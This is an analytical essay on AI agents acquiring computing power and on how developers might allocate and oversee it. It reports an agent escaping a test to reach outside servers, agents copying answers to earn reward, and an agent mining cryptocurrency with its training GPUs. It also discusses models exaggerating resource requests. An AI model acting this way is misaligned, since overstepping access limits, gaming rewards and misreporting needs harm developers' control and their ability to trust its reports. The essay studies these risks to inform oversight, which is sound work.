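### What have agents taken, and why?

In a more serious case in July 2026, an OpenAI agent escaped a cybersecurity test and reached outside systems, including servers of the AI company Hugging Face. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* classes the agent's access to the open internet as unauthorised resource acquisition. The agent was apparently still trying to solve its assigned test, according to a source quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

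The evidence therefore points to a narrow motive. The agent gained access to systems it had no right to use, but nothing suggests that it wanted to stockpile computing power for later. Omohundro's chess robot doesn't need a broader motive either, since it breaks into systems only to play better chess.

OpenAI had seen signs of the problem weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a training run in which agents increasingly exploited their surroundings when their proper tools were missing or broken. One agent that had to recreate a program found a way to reach the original, copied the answer and received a reward for success. OpenAI says such rewards can reinforce the behaviour. The reward depended on the result, so the agent could earn it by copying the program instead of writing it.

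*Let It Flow* (2025) reports the clearest case of an agent misusing computing power. During training, ROME, an agent that writes and runs code, diverted some of the graphics processors provided for it to mining cryptocurrency, which means earning digital money by doing calculations. It also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. The developers began investigating after a firewall at Alibaba Cloud flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. They first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the traffic recurred over several runs, and they found from their own records that the alerts coincided with periods when the agent was using tools and running code.

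Nobody had asked for the mining, and the agent's tasks didn't require it. Mining took computing power away from training, so it was a strange way to improve later performance unless the agent expected to spend the money on something more useful. *Let It Flow* offers no evidence that the agent had such a plan or any use for the coins. The mining therefore doesn't clearly fit Omohundro's argument, even though money is useful for almost any goal. The paper calls the events "instrumental side effects", but only "side effects" is well supported. The agent may have repeated a pattern from its training data, or stumbled on the behaviour while trying different actions.

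People write about these alarming incidents because they are unusual. Two sets of tests from 2026 give a better idea of how often current models behave this way. In *SysAdmin*, the research group Propensity Labs made models the administrators of a simulated computer system and looked for five kinds of power-seeking, including acquiring resources. After correcting for errors in the automated judging, the group estimated each model's rate at between 0 and about 5%. When the group explicitly told models to seek power, it detected every case, so the low rates probably aren't due to an insensitive test. Specification gaming and resistance to a change of goal were more pronounced problems.

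*Instrumental Choices* (2026) tested whether agents would break a rule when doing so would help them complete a task, and they rarely did. Making the rule-breaking shortcut more useful, or necessary to complete the task, had more effect than telling the agent that the stakes were high. The tests produced no direct evidence of coherent planning against users.

This result fits the argument about inputs fairly well. If agents respond to how much a forbidden step would help, they should be more likely to take computing power when a little more would help their work a lot. The result also suggests that developers can make this less likely by giving an agent what its task requires. Low rates are only partly reassuring, however, because developers run their models very often, and a model that misbehaves once in 1,000 tasks will misbehave about 1,000 times in a million.

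### An allowance, a request or a budget

How much a model gains from taking computing power depends partly on what honest ways it has to get it. A developer could give it a fixed allowance, let it ask for more, or give it a budget to spend as it likes. The formula from the ten-season example helps to compare these arrangements. Suppose the quality of one piece of work is 100*k*/(*k* + 1), where *k* is now the number of units of computing power the model uses.

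| Units of computing power | Quality of the work | Added by the last unit |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 83.3 | 3.3 |
| 6 | 85.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 87.5 | 1.8 |
| 8 | 88.9 | 1.4 |

A test described in Jack Clark's newsletter gives an agent a fixed allowance of experiments, computing power and actions. The agent has to work out how well an unknown material conducts and stores heat. It receives the results of one experiment and may design four more. The limit rewards careful choices because the agent can't replace a wasted experiment.

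A model limited to four units still has an incentive to acquire a fifth, which would improve its work by 3.3 points, but it has no legitimate way to get one. The outcome then depends on whether the model keeps to the limit and whether the developer can enforce it. The developer also has an incentive to acquire more, since it decides whether to increase next year's allowance.

Now suppose the model can ask the developer for more computing power. Each unit costs the developer as much as it values two points of quality, so it should approve a fifth unit and a sixth, but not a seventh, which would add less than two points. The model then has less to gain by theft. With unlimited stolen computing power, it could gain almost 20 points over what it achieves with its fixed allowance of four units, but only about 14 over what it could achieve with the six units available by asking.

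But the model doesn't pay for what it requests. If it cares only about the quality of its work, it will want the seventh unit and every one after it. It can get the seventh by claiming that the unit will add two points when the true figure is 1.8, so its incentive to take computing power becomes an incentive to exaggerate. Caring about the quality of its work would not by itself keep the model from exaggerating, but honesty would, as it would for Grietzer's human supporters.

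Developers can at least check such claims by giving a model six units for some tasks and seven for others, then comparing the results. The Stockfish project tests its changes this way, which works because it can play thousands of games. Anand could not test whether he needed a bigger computer this way, because he could not play Topalov a thousand times. A model that does the same kind of work every day is much easier to test, but a developer will have less evidence when a request concerns one large, unusual project.

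A model that manages its own budget has a reason to economise, because what it uses on one problem is no longer available for the next. Chess programs already manage their time this way. Stockfish, for example, decides how long to think about each move but can't add time to its clock. Letting a program manage its own resources therefore doesn't by itself make it seek more.

Money is different if the model can earn more of it. Suppose a model has enough money for four units of computing power. It uses one unit on paid work for somebody else, which earns enough to buy three more before its own task begins. It can then use six units on the task instead of four, which raises the quality of its work from 80 to 85.7. A model with this kind of budget has a reason to look for profitable work, and perhaps to keep looking as long as the returns are good. ROME's mining was a crude way to exchange computing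 power for money, although there is no sign that the agent meant to buy anything.

A developer could forbid the model to earn computing power, or cancel whatever it hasn't used by the end of the task. The second rule prevents saving but encourages waste, as office budgets that expire at the end of the financial year often do. A model that can carry over unused computing power will use it more sensibly, but it will also have a reason to build up reserves if it cares about its later work.

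### When models do the developer's work

In all three arrangements, somebody other than the model decides how much computing power it should get. The model has more influence over that decision when it works for the developer. According to Faisal, AI systems at Google DeepMind already help to design new models, adjust their settings, generate training data and find errors. A model that designs an experiment must also estimate how much computing power the experiment needs. Asking for that power is part of doing the job well, just as a grandmaster's second, if they were good at the job, would say that the team needed a faster computer.

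A chess player who wants only to play well gains nothing by training a successor, but a model whose job is to build a better model succeeds when that successor performs well. Computing power for training is one of the main things the successor needs, so judging the model only on the quality of its research would encourage it to seek far more computing power than its own answers require.

In November 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an investigation of how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. According to the summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR's main estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a wide uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. AI doing AI research probably accounted for most of the acceleration. METR observed no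 bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent progress from accelerating further.

That last finding matters because falling returns kept the agent with ten seasons from acquiring much. If better models keep finding productive uses for more computers, another computer may be worth having even when there are already many.

It is also becoming harder to separate what the computers contributed from what the models did. Anthropic has a safety threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that progress meets the threshold if it is about twice as fast as before and the cause is plausibly automation, not faster growth in computing power or other inputs. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already crossed it. Distinguishing automation from inputs is sensible, but a model that chooses better experiments gets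 more out of the same computers, and its success gives the company a reason to buy more.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes ways to track such changes, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. A rising share could mean that computers are replacing researchers or that chips have become more expensive, but it wouldn't show who decided to buy the chips. To find that out, a developer would need to record how much computing power its models requested, how much they allocated without human approval, and how often somebody refused their requests.

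Refusals of a model's requests for computing power matter most, but a human reviewer may have to rely on forecasts the model made and test results it collected. A second copy of the model may share the first copy's standard and approve requests for the same reasons. Small exaggerations also become expensive, since 1% of Alphabet's original spending plan for 2026 is about $1.8 billion. An independent reviewer would need to be able to rerun some of the tests and have a reason to care about what else the money could do.
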